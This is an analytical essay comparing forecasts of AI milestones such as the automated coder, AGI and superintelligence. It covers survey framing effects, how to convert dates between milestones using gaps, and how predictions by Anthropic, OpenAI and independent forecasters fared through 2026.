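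The median answer of 70 years for occupations would have been later than at least 85% of the answers about tasks, and the median answer of 20 years for tasks would have been among the earliest 15% or so for occupations. A researcher with typical views can therefore look like an extreme optimist or sceptic if a reader mistakes which question they were answering.

Ratios may be a fairer measure than years, because people who expect a long wait also tend to be vaguer about its length. Changing the definition multiplies the median wait by 3.5, while late respondents expect a wait 7 times as long as early respondents do for tasks and 10 times as long for occupations. If the answers to each question follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and we pool equal numbers from the two questions, the definition accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation and differences between forecasters account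 for the rest. This rough estimate suggests that agreeing on definitions would remove a substantial part of the disagreement but leave most of it.

Other things that move the date do so by less than the definition:

- Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% on the task question after 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities did so after 17. The milestone was identical for both groups.
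- The combined task date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.
- Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected the task milestone 11 years sooner than everyone else.

AI researchers seem to underestimate how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, 44% answered "not much" and 10% answered "a lot".

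A much smaller poll from October 2026 asked the same people about several milestones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training, and superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best experts across many fields. About 22% thought AGI already existed, but only 6% thought superintelligence did, so the definition clearly matters here too. But on AGI alone, answers ranged from "it exists" to "never" (4%), with a median of three to five years. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it does show that people given the same definition can still disagree about whether something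 has already met it.

Adamczewski combines the two survey dates. He treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question, gives them equal weight and takes the median, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He worries that readers otherwise pick the date they like. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 preprint, seven gave at least one of the two dates; six gave only the task date and one gave both. His concern is justified, and 2073 may be a reasonable headline figure for the survey as a whole. But it isn't much use for comparing plans, because a plan that dates one milestone should be compared with answers about that milestone, and 2073 combines answers about both.

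### Is the effect only noise?

A sceptic could argue that this evidence shows very little about definitions, because the respondents may have had no settled opinions. They may have entered whatever number came to mind and would have given different ones a few hours later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, introduced the 2023 results as "a very large survey full of contradictions".

Carelessness of that kind would scatter the answers widely, but it wouldn't push the occupation date later than the task date in all four surveys, because random errors mostly cancel out among hundreds of people. The effect is systematic, though its cause is unclear.

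The sceptic has a stronger case for doubting the accuracy of the dates. Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and point out that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" and not merely divided. His distribution of answers about occupations fits that description, with one large cluster of people near 0% and another near 100% for 2080 and 2100. The two groups may really disagree, or they may have read the question differently.

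So it would be unwise to rely on either 2047 or 2116 as a prediction. The people who write transition plans are open to the same effect, which matters when comparing their dates. A company head who thinks about AI doing "any task" may name an early year, but might have named a much later one if the interviewer had asked about nurses, electricians and judges.

The effect may well be weaker for some plan authors than for survey respondents, who answered many questions in one sitting. Forecasters who date several milestones can see when their dates are out of order and correct them. Lifland, for instance, directly considered the interval between the superhuman coder and AGI. Authors who publish a single year can't check their dates this way. We can't tell from the surveys how large the effect is for either kind of author, particularly as AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably has too few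 researchers from the leading AI companies.

It would also be a mistake to use the 69 years to convert dates, for example by adding them to a plan's date for AI that can do every task. The figure measures how differently two groups answered two questions. Nobody in the survey predicted that machines would master every task and then take another 69 years to master every job. Converting a date requires an estimate of the time between the two events.

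## Converting a date for one milestone into a date for another

A date for one milestone can limit the possible dates for another even when we have no idea how much time will pass between them. If milestone B implies milestone A, A can't arrive after B, so every percentile of B's arrival date is at least as late as the same percentile of A's.

In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of "AI R&D parity" by the end of 2028 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Parity is the point at which the leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave a 26% chance of full automation by the same date, meaning that firing all those people would slow AI research by only about 5%. A company with full automation would surely have passed parity already, so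 a forecast above 30% for full automation would have been inconsistent.

The same rule applies to Anthropic's claim that powerful AI will be built by 20 January 2029. Greenblatt takes powerful AI to include nearly full automation of AI research, so it would almost certainly qualify as an automated coder, and it would meet OpenAI's loose definition of an automated AI researcher. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic gives powerful AI an 80% chance by that day. If so, Anthropic has to give each of these two milestones at least an 80% chance by then.

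Anthropic's date for powerful AI gives only a latest date for the automated coder, which Anthropic might expect two years earlier or two weeks earlier. It gives no latest date for superintelligence, because a system can meet the definition of powerful AI without being superintelligent.

Even so, this bound can prove that two forecasters disagree. As of September 2025, Anthropic still expected powerful AI by roughly early 2027. If "expect" means a chance above 50%, this implies a chance above 50% that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 at the latest. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder was early 2032. They therefore disagreed by at least four and a half years about when the automated coder would arrive, regardless of what either expected after that.

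### Adding the gap

To get an actual date for B, we need the gap:

*T(B) = T(A) + G*

T(A) and T(B) are the arrival dates of the two milestones, and G is the time between them. All three are uncertain. Adding the median gap to someone's median for A usually doesn't give the median for B.

Suppose A arrives in 2027 (30%), 2029 (30%) or 2034 (40%). B follows one year later (60%) or six years later (40%), and the length of the gap doesn't depend on when A arrives. A's median is 2029 and the median gap is one year, so the shortcut gives 2030. These are the actual chances for B:

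| B arrives | Year of A + gap | Chance | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2027 + 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2030 | 2029 + 1 | 18% | 36% |
| 2033 | 2027 + 6 | 12% | 48% |
| 2035 | 2029 + 6 or 2034 + 1 | 36% | 84% |
| 2040 | 2034 + 6 | 16% | 100% |

B's median is 2035, five years later than the shortcut gives. B arrives by 2030 only if A is early and the gap is short. Each has a 60% chance, but the chance of both is 36%.

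The same mistake is possible in reverse. Someone who sees only the two medians, 2029 and 2035, might subtract them and conclude that this forecaster expects a six-year gap, when the forecaster thinks one year is more likely. Greenblatt warns about this using his own forecasts. His medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones is about 1.75 years. The second figure applies only if parity arrives before 2035, which probably accounts for some of the difference. He explains that the wait for parity and the wait from parity to TED-AI both have a long tail of very late outcomes, and these tails compound when we add the waits.

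Adding the average gap to A's average date does give B's average date. In the example, A's average date is 2030.4 and the average gap is three years, so B's average date is 2033.4. But forecasters rarely publish average dates, and for good reason, since a milestone that might never arrive has no average date.

The conversion so far assumes that the gap doesn't depend on when A arrives, but it may. Greenblatt thinks an earlier arrival tends to go with a shorter gap, and says that if parity came in mid-2028, he'd expect TED-AI to follow sooner than it otherwise would. A plausible reason is that he expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, so if a milestone were reached before then, faster growth would help AI reach the next one.

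If the one-year gap always follows an arrival in 2027 or 2029, and the six-year gap always follows an arrival in 2034, then B arrives in 2028 (30%), 2030 (30%) or 2040 (40%). The median is 2030, which is exactly what the shortcut gives. The average is still 2033.4, because the chance of B arriving in 2040 has risen from 16% to 40%.

Early arrivals could also go with long gaps. Companies might automate coding early because it's unusually easy to check, and that would do little to speed up everything else. Greenblatt's observations give this some support. He found AI far better at software tasks that are easy to verify than at others, while its "taste" and judgment were poor in many areas and improving more slowly. If we pair the six-year gaps with the earliest arrivals in the example, B's median is 2033.

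The gaps and the dates for A have the same probabilities in all three versions, but B's median date is 2030, 2033 or 2035 depending on the version. Someone with only a median date for A and a median gap can't tell which is right.

### Published gaps

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate what comes next:

| Milestone | Median | 80% interval | Date in the scenario |
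|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

These dates come from dividing the time each stage would take people working without AI by how much AI speeds up the research. The first stage has a 15% chance of taking no time, and otherwise needs about four years of human research. A superhuman coder makes research five times faster, which would shorten those four years to about ten months, and a superhuman researcher makes it 25 times faster, which would shorten them to about two months. The speed rises during the stage, and the simulation gives a median length of 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

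The second and third stages require much more research, but by then AI is doing it at 25 to 2,000 times the human pace. Their median durations are 0.3 and 0.16 years. The medians for the three stages add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole period from coder to superintelligence is 13 months, so stage medians can't simply be added, even within one forecast. The scenario also takes nine months, from March to December 2027, though this may be a coincidence.

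Kokotajlo and Lifland gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2100, even if a superhuman coder existed in March 2027. Converting that coder date into "superintelligence in 2028" keeps the median but omits the late end of the interval, which is more than seventy years later.

FutureSearch's median gaps were longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's, at 0.55 years for the first stage and one year for the second. But its 90th percentile for the second stage was 2.1 years, while theirs was 56 years.

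In April 2025, Lifland made his own AGI forecast by adding a year to his median for the superhuman coder. That year is best read as the difference between two medians, since he was converting one into the other. He may well have considered a shorter gap between the two milestones most typical.

For April 2026, we can work out the gaps from how far the forecasts had moved. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Progress in AI coding over the previous three to five months had been faster than the group expected. Both men's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Their January medians for TED-AI were December 2030 and January 2035, which gives:

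| | Automated coder | TED-AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | About 1 year |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 | About 3 years |

The TED-AI dates were calculated from rounded figures, so they could be off by a few months. Kokotajlo's date is consistent with the group's chart, which one reader read as showing a 50% chance by July 2029. The gaps between the dates for the two milestones were about the same in January, because both dates have since moved by similar amounts. What the group learned in early 2026 changed when it expected AI to take over coding, but had little effect on how long it expected the rest to take.

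In April, the two men's median dates for TED-AI were about four years apart. Two of those years came from disagreement about when coding would be automated, and the other two from disagreement about what would follow. Comparing only their coding dates would therefore miss half of their disagreement about AGI.

Greenblatt also gives dates for a milestone that includes physical work. This milestone, "AI stack + conflict parity", covers everything needed to maintain and improve AI, from mining to chip design, as well as winning wars. His median for it is late 2034, nearly four years after his median of early 2031 for AI R&D parity. He reports that Ajeya Cotra's medians for two similar milestones are early 2030 and mid-2032, about two and a half years apart, though her second milestone leaves out war. These are differences between medians too, so both forecasters may think the actual gap will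 probably be shorter.

Unlike the people above, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a long gap. In *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote for AI as Normal Technology after OpenAI released o3 in spring 2025, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even after it becomes capable enough, as electricity, computing and the internet did. They expect this because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments have to change laws.

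This is an estimate of the time from capability to use, and they don't put a number on the time from AGI to superintelligence. They do doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, because it may need data from social interaction and the physical world, and because computing power costs money. Researchers may also crowd around popular ideas and miss better ones. They write that we might have AGI "while being far from recursive self-improvement, or vice versa". (Recursive self-improvement is AI making better AI, which then does the same.)

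Converting a date for TED-AI into a date for Charter AGI depends on how we read the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. If the definition describes what AI could do, Charter AGI might arrive around the same time as TED-AI, or even before it. But Narayanan and Kapoor read it as describing the state of the world, so Charter AGI's arrival would depend on decisions such as whether society lets AI run large medical experiments on people. On their reading, we'd have to add decades to the TED-AI date.

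### The August 2026 update

In August 2026, AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier. It had also changed how it estimates the date of the automated coder, the milestone from which its conversions start.

The old method relied on AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. For an 80% success rate, Kokotajlo's median estimate in April was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. In the discussion of the April update, Lifland said that switching from Kokotajlo's figure to his own moved the model's date from October 2028 to December 2029.

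Uncertainty about how fast time horizons grow is an even bigger problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the group's model, which has 33 parameters to METR's eight, for being too sensitive to one of them. Changing this parameter, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Any such error in the starting date carries over in full to every later milestone, so whether the gap is one year or three matters much less than a possible 21-year shift.

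The group accepted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added two other ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

*months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]*

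Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an automated coder, with the uplift minus one doubling every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

The date depends a good deal on the uplift today, which is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 found an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought that was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

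Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method. They admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, although they tried to choose the inputs without looking at the results first.

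The update also changed the gap. The old model let a company benefit from better algorithms without accounting for the time needed to train a new AI with them. Adding that time made very fast takeoffs less likely and takeoff in general somewhat slower. But Kokotajlo and Lifland each adjusted the model's takeoff to be faster in their own forecasts, Lifland mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips or automates the wider economy.

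Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecasts with the group for the first time, gave each simulated takeoff an equal chance of being capped at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. This halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten years by three quarters. He also gave each takeoff a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months, in case AI research has slow steps that the model leaves out.

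His adjustments are reasonable, but they are guesses about how long the gap between milestones will be. The model produces a range of gaps, and its users then remove the ones they don't believe.

### Whose view of takeoff?

A general objection to conversion is that it can produce a forecast nobody made. If we add Kokotajlo's gap to Anthropic's date for powerful AI, we get a date for superintelligence that neither of them gave. The conversion also depends on who does it. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will get an early date for superintelligence from every plan, while someone who expects a slow one will get later dates that make the same plans look cautious.

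A forecaster's judgment about what a model leaves out can greatly change the gap between two milestones. Lifland's January 2026 forecasts for the automated coder and TED-AI were about three years apart. His model's dates must have been about six years apart, because he had moved each one a year and a half towards the other to account for what the model left out.

A single input can matter almost as much. For takeoff, the most important input is how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 3.0 in April 2026, and Lifland's was 2.1. In the discussion that followed AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland said that putting his figure into Kokotajlo's settings lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

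The evidence behind such inputs is thin. For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research, and got speedups of 417, 26 and 24 times. They thought 417 was too high and settled on 25. One of the other two methods drew on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers and a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other started from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose estimates of the speedup to AI progress as a whole averaged about fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because software accounts for only about half of progress, then multiplied it by 2.5 because their AI would be as good as the best researcher. Both adjustments are defensible, but most of the final figure comes from them rather than from the interviews.

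Any conversion depends partly on the opinion of the person doing it, but we can limit that influence by using the forecaster's own gap between the two milestones if one has been published. Lifland's coder date should therefore be paired with Lifland's AGI date, and it would be wrong to add Kokotajlo's one-year gap to Lifland's mid-2030 date.

If a plan's author hasn't published a gap between the two milestones, it's better to convert with both a short gap and a long one and report both dates. For a plan that expects automated coding in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's one-year gap puts TED-AI in mid-2029, and Lifland's three-year gap puts it in mid-2031. Both dates are approximate because the gaps are differences between medians and might not apply to another person's forecast. But if two plans disagree whichever gap is used, the conversion probably didn't cause the disagreement.

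Conversions are also more reliable between milestones that are close together. Converting a date for an automated coder into one for an automated researcher requires one contested step, while converting it into one for superintelligence requires several, and each step adds uncertainty.

### When the order breaks

Adding gaps also assumes that we know which milestone comes first. AI's abilities are uneven, and they might not develop in the order forecasters expect.

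AI 2027 forecasts that AI will master coding before research taste, on the grounds that code is easier to check. But in August 2026, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste. In those results, Claude Opus 5 already matched "expert humans" on tasks with verifiable answers. If AI masters research taste before it masters coding, the first automated coder could also be a superhuman researcher, and the two milestones would arrive on the same date.

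These results call for caution, because P-Zero hasn't published them and AI tends to do best where it can check its answers. Greenblatt's experience in the spring suggested the opposite. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, his biggest obstacle was AI that made poor choices or wrongly rated its work as good. Opus 5 is newer than the models he used, so both findings could be right.

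The formula still works if B arrives before A, but G has to allow for that order unless B implies A. TED-AI could arrive before the automated coder if, for instance, it matched every expert but needed too much computing power to replace a company's coders using 5% of the company's supply. That seems unlikely, so assuming a positive gap between those two milestones does little harm. But either order is plausible for TED-AI and Charter AGI, so adding a fixed number of years to convert between them would be indefensible.

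The milestones can also be too vague for a short gap between dates to mean much. One reader of the April update objected that no company will ever have to choose between laying off its human engineers and giving up AI. There is a long stretch between when losing the engineers would ruin the company and when it has already let them go because they weren't worth their salaries. The group conceded the weakness but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. If that stretch lasts a year, two people who agree about everything that will happen could still date the automated coder a year apart.

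### Is AGI worth converting to?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone, because no level of capability leads to a sudden change in AI's effects. They would therefore reject converting the plans' dates into a common date for AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone, since nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither a clear milestone nor immediate effects. People already disagreed about whether o3 was AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we'll identify AGI only in retrospect, once we know what a system went on to do. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently.

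They also separate capability, which belongs to an AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes both. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments require permission. A forecast of powerful AI is therefore partly a forecast of human choices, and on this view those choices matter more than the date the capability appears.

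They make a good case against using AGI as a trigger for policy and against assuming that the economy will change in the same year, but this matters less for comparing plans. A common milestone only has to be an event that the authors could all date, so that we can see whether they disagree, and it needn't be the moment when everything changes. We could compare two people's forecasts of when the first commercial fusion plant will open without believing that the opening day would affect anyone's electricity bill.

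Their argument does affect which milestone to choose. They accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, that it might have some sudden effects, and that the world should have early warning systems for it. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it. The automation of AI research is a milestone closer to what they think is worth watching for, and AI Futures Project expects it to set off a fast takeoff. Both sides could therefore use a date for it, even though they disagree about almost everything that would follow.

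## Predictions whose dates have arrived

One of the first predictions to come due was about coding. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The 90% prediction was therefore due by September 2025. That November, Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he thought it hadn't come true, though he found the situation "somewhat complicated".

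Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, his prediction had come true by then, but up to a year late. If he meant everyone's code, this figure doesn't show whether he was right.

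Greenblatt also thought the share of code was a poor thing to predict. Anthropic's employees said Claude was making them only 20–40% faster, even though AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed. A prediction like this can come true without the jump in productivity that people expect with it.

### Anthropic's window for powerful AI

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" is still open. The window began on 1 September 2026 and ends on 30 April or 30 June 2027, depending on how broadly we read "early". In November 2025 Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He proposed that it will have clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't pass any of his three tests, which cover AI research, remote scientific work and remote white-collar jobs.

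We can use this rule to judge when the prediction has failed, but not when it has come true. If AI could run all of Anthropic's research by June 2027 but made a poor accountant, it would pass one test and fail another, and both sides could claim to be right. Greenblatt expects the research test to be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The other two tests could take longer because AI would need time to learn each job. Anthropic also never promised to release powerful AI to the public, so the evidence might stay inside the company for a while.

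If the prediction failed, that wouldn't prove much on its own. Greenblatt assumes Anthropic gave it a 50% chance of coming true, while he gave it 6%. With those probabilities, failure would favour his view by less than two to one, while success would favour Anthropic's by more than eight to one.

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suspected that powerful AI would arrive in "much less than 5 years". He didn't withdraw his earlier prediction, but this looser estimate would also fit powerful AI arriving in 2028.

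### Greenblatt's stages

To test Anthropic's prediction before mid-2027, Greenblatt worked out what 2026 would have to look like if it was right. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI roughly matching Anthropic's definition of powerful AI arrives in September 2027. In October 2025 he judged that real AI was about four months behind the scenario, at the level it describes for June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to go from that level to powerful AI. Anthropic's prediction left about 17 months if powerful AI arrived in March 2027, so he shortened every interval to roughly 60% of its length.

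| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months, and does most of a junior research engineer's job with some management |
| December 2026 | – | Does all or nearly all research engineering, much faster than people |
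| February 2027 | – | Does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

A fivefold speed-up means AI helps the company as much as if its engineers thought, typed and talked five times faster. It doesn't mean AI itself improves five times faster, because research also depends on computing power and on choosing good experiments. Greenblatt estimated that even a tenfold speed-up of engineers might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

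These are his guesses about what Anthropic must have expected, and Anthropic never endorsed them. If a company expected a sudden breakthrough, its prediction could still come true even if it missed every stage.

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that in December 2026 AI would only be at the stage Anthropic's timeline set for March 2026. One reason was that the timeline required progress far above existing trends. He also thought AI might need another one to four years to get from automating engineering to powerful AI. Even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not.

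### How 2026 has gone

Greenblatt suggested checking the stages against METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully 50% of the time. He guessed that the horizon for real tasks inside an AI company was about half as long. When he wrote, METR's trend pointed to a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, about nine months ahead of that trend. By Greenblatt's guess, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to about 8 hours on real tasks, or one working day, which matches the March stage.

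After that, METR's measurements could no longer be used to check the predictions. The June stage requires two-week tasks, or about 80 working hours, which corresponds to a METR horizon of 160 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

The last measure is the speed-up of engineers, for which the figures vary widely. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 in April, which would put the company ahead of the June stage. But the LessWrong post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* disputes this figure and quotes a low-confidence guess of about 1.75 for research engineering, just short of the March stage. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, more than double the figure for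 the September stage.

METR considered these answers very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Employees had put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. People had raised similar doubts about an earlier system card, a document Anthropic publishes with a new model. That card gave a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, one participant suspected that the numbers were inflated and pointed out that, if they were accurate, progress was ahead of even *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's timeline.

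The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's unpublished data and interviewed its staff for eleven weeks, until the end of October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the change to AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

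We can compare this roughly with Greenblatt's stages. An index that grows 1.9 times as fast has sped up by 90%, and 80% of that is 72%. This is slightly more than the 70% Greenblatt expected from engineers working ten times faster, so by his conversion Anthropic would have passed the September stage.

There are good reasons to doubt this result. His conversion covers only engineering, and Claude may also be helping with other parts of research. METR warned that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have made progress only 24% faster. But the central estimate is well above Greenblatt's prediction for the year, which thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls as a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

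Anthropic looks further behind on autonomy. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

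METR found much the same in October. Employees told it that research was advancing mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The December stage requires AI to do nearly all research engineering, so Anthropic would have had to make a lot of progress in two months to reach it.

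Greenblatt had said in advance that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, with even odds by the start of 2031, if June 2026 brought a roughly threefold speed-up and success on multi-week tasks. People dispute whether June met those conditions. In spring 2026 he gave full automation of AI research a 26% chance by the end of 2028, so he must have thought powerful AI by early 2027 much less likely. METR's findings may have changed his mind since, but on the evidence up to early November, Anthropic's prediction still looks more likely to fail than to succeed.

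### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains an easier milestone, which has already produced the kind of dispute that powerful AI could bring. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes it as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling. Then its status changed several times in one week:

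- On 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, that the company had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".
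- On 9 November Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It didn't consider that this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the statement to investors was about the progress Anthropic expected from later models. But someone trying to date the milestone could choose July, November or "not yet", and support any of these with a statement by someone who had seen the company's data.

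METR's central estimate is that the pace has doubled, but METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, Anthropic meets the prediction if the pace only has to double while AI is assisting, but falls just short if AI has to double it by itself, because 80% of the extra speed gives 1.8 times. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to say with confidence whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

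### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had succeeded, based on its own definition and measurements.

The claim is hard to dispute because OpenAI's definition sets no limit on how much people may help. People had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is consistent with the definition, though someone who expected an intern to finish an afternoon's work alone might call it a failure. The definition also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and these would presumably need more help.

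OpenAI's descriptions of the system differ too. In August the company demonstrated an automated research system that could do a week of a junior AI researcher's work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME article. A junior researcher's week and a skilled researcher's few days could be similar amounts of work or differ severalfold.

OpenAI would have had to publish a list of tasks, a required success rate and a maximum number of interventions in advance for outsiders to check the claim. It could still do this for its automated researcher, due in March 2028. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's goals, he said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

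### Whether AGI already exists

Altman told Heath (2026) that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI, but that "by the end of the year" it would have an internal system he would call AGI. TIME published the article, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, on 26 August 2026, so the deadline is 31 December 2026.

This means only Altman can judge whether his prediction came true. He could declare success at the end of the year without presenting any evidence, and no outsider could prove him wrong.

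Altman's idea of AGI also seems to have moved away from the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that he considers the ability to "invent new things" especially close to what he means by AGI, and that he hoped Astra would be OpenAI's first model to do so in a significant way. A model that made mathematical discoveries but couldn't handle routine work such as payroll might meet his definition but not the Charter's.

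In the same article, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae cautions that this is an internal estimate and that nobody has a scale for measuring it. Chen's estimate also doesn't include a date. If the first 80% took the nearly eleven years since OpenAI's founding, the last 20% would take until about 2029 at the same speed.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". This benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the benchmark, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. ARC Prize treats the first figure as the fair comparison with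 other models, and it said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

An independent body ran the tests and published both scores, so the disagreement here is clearly about whether OpenAI's memory features should count as part of the model. Resolving it would not establish whether Astra is AGI. A low score on tasks that people find easy is good evidence that a system lacks some human ability, but a perfect score shows only that it has the abilities the benchmark tests.

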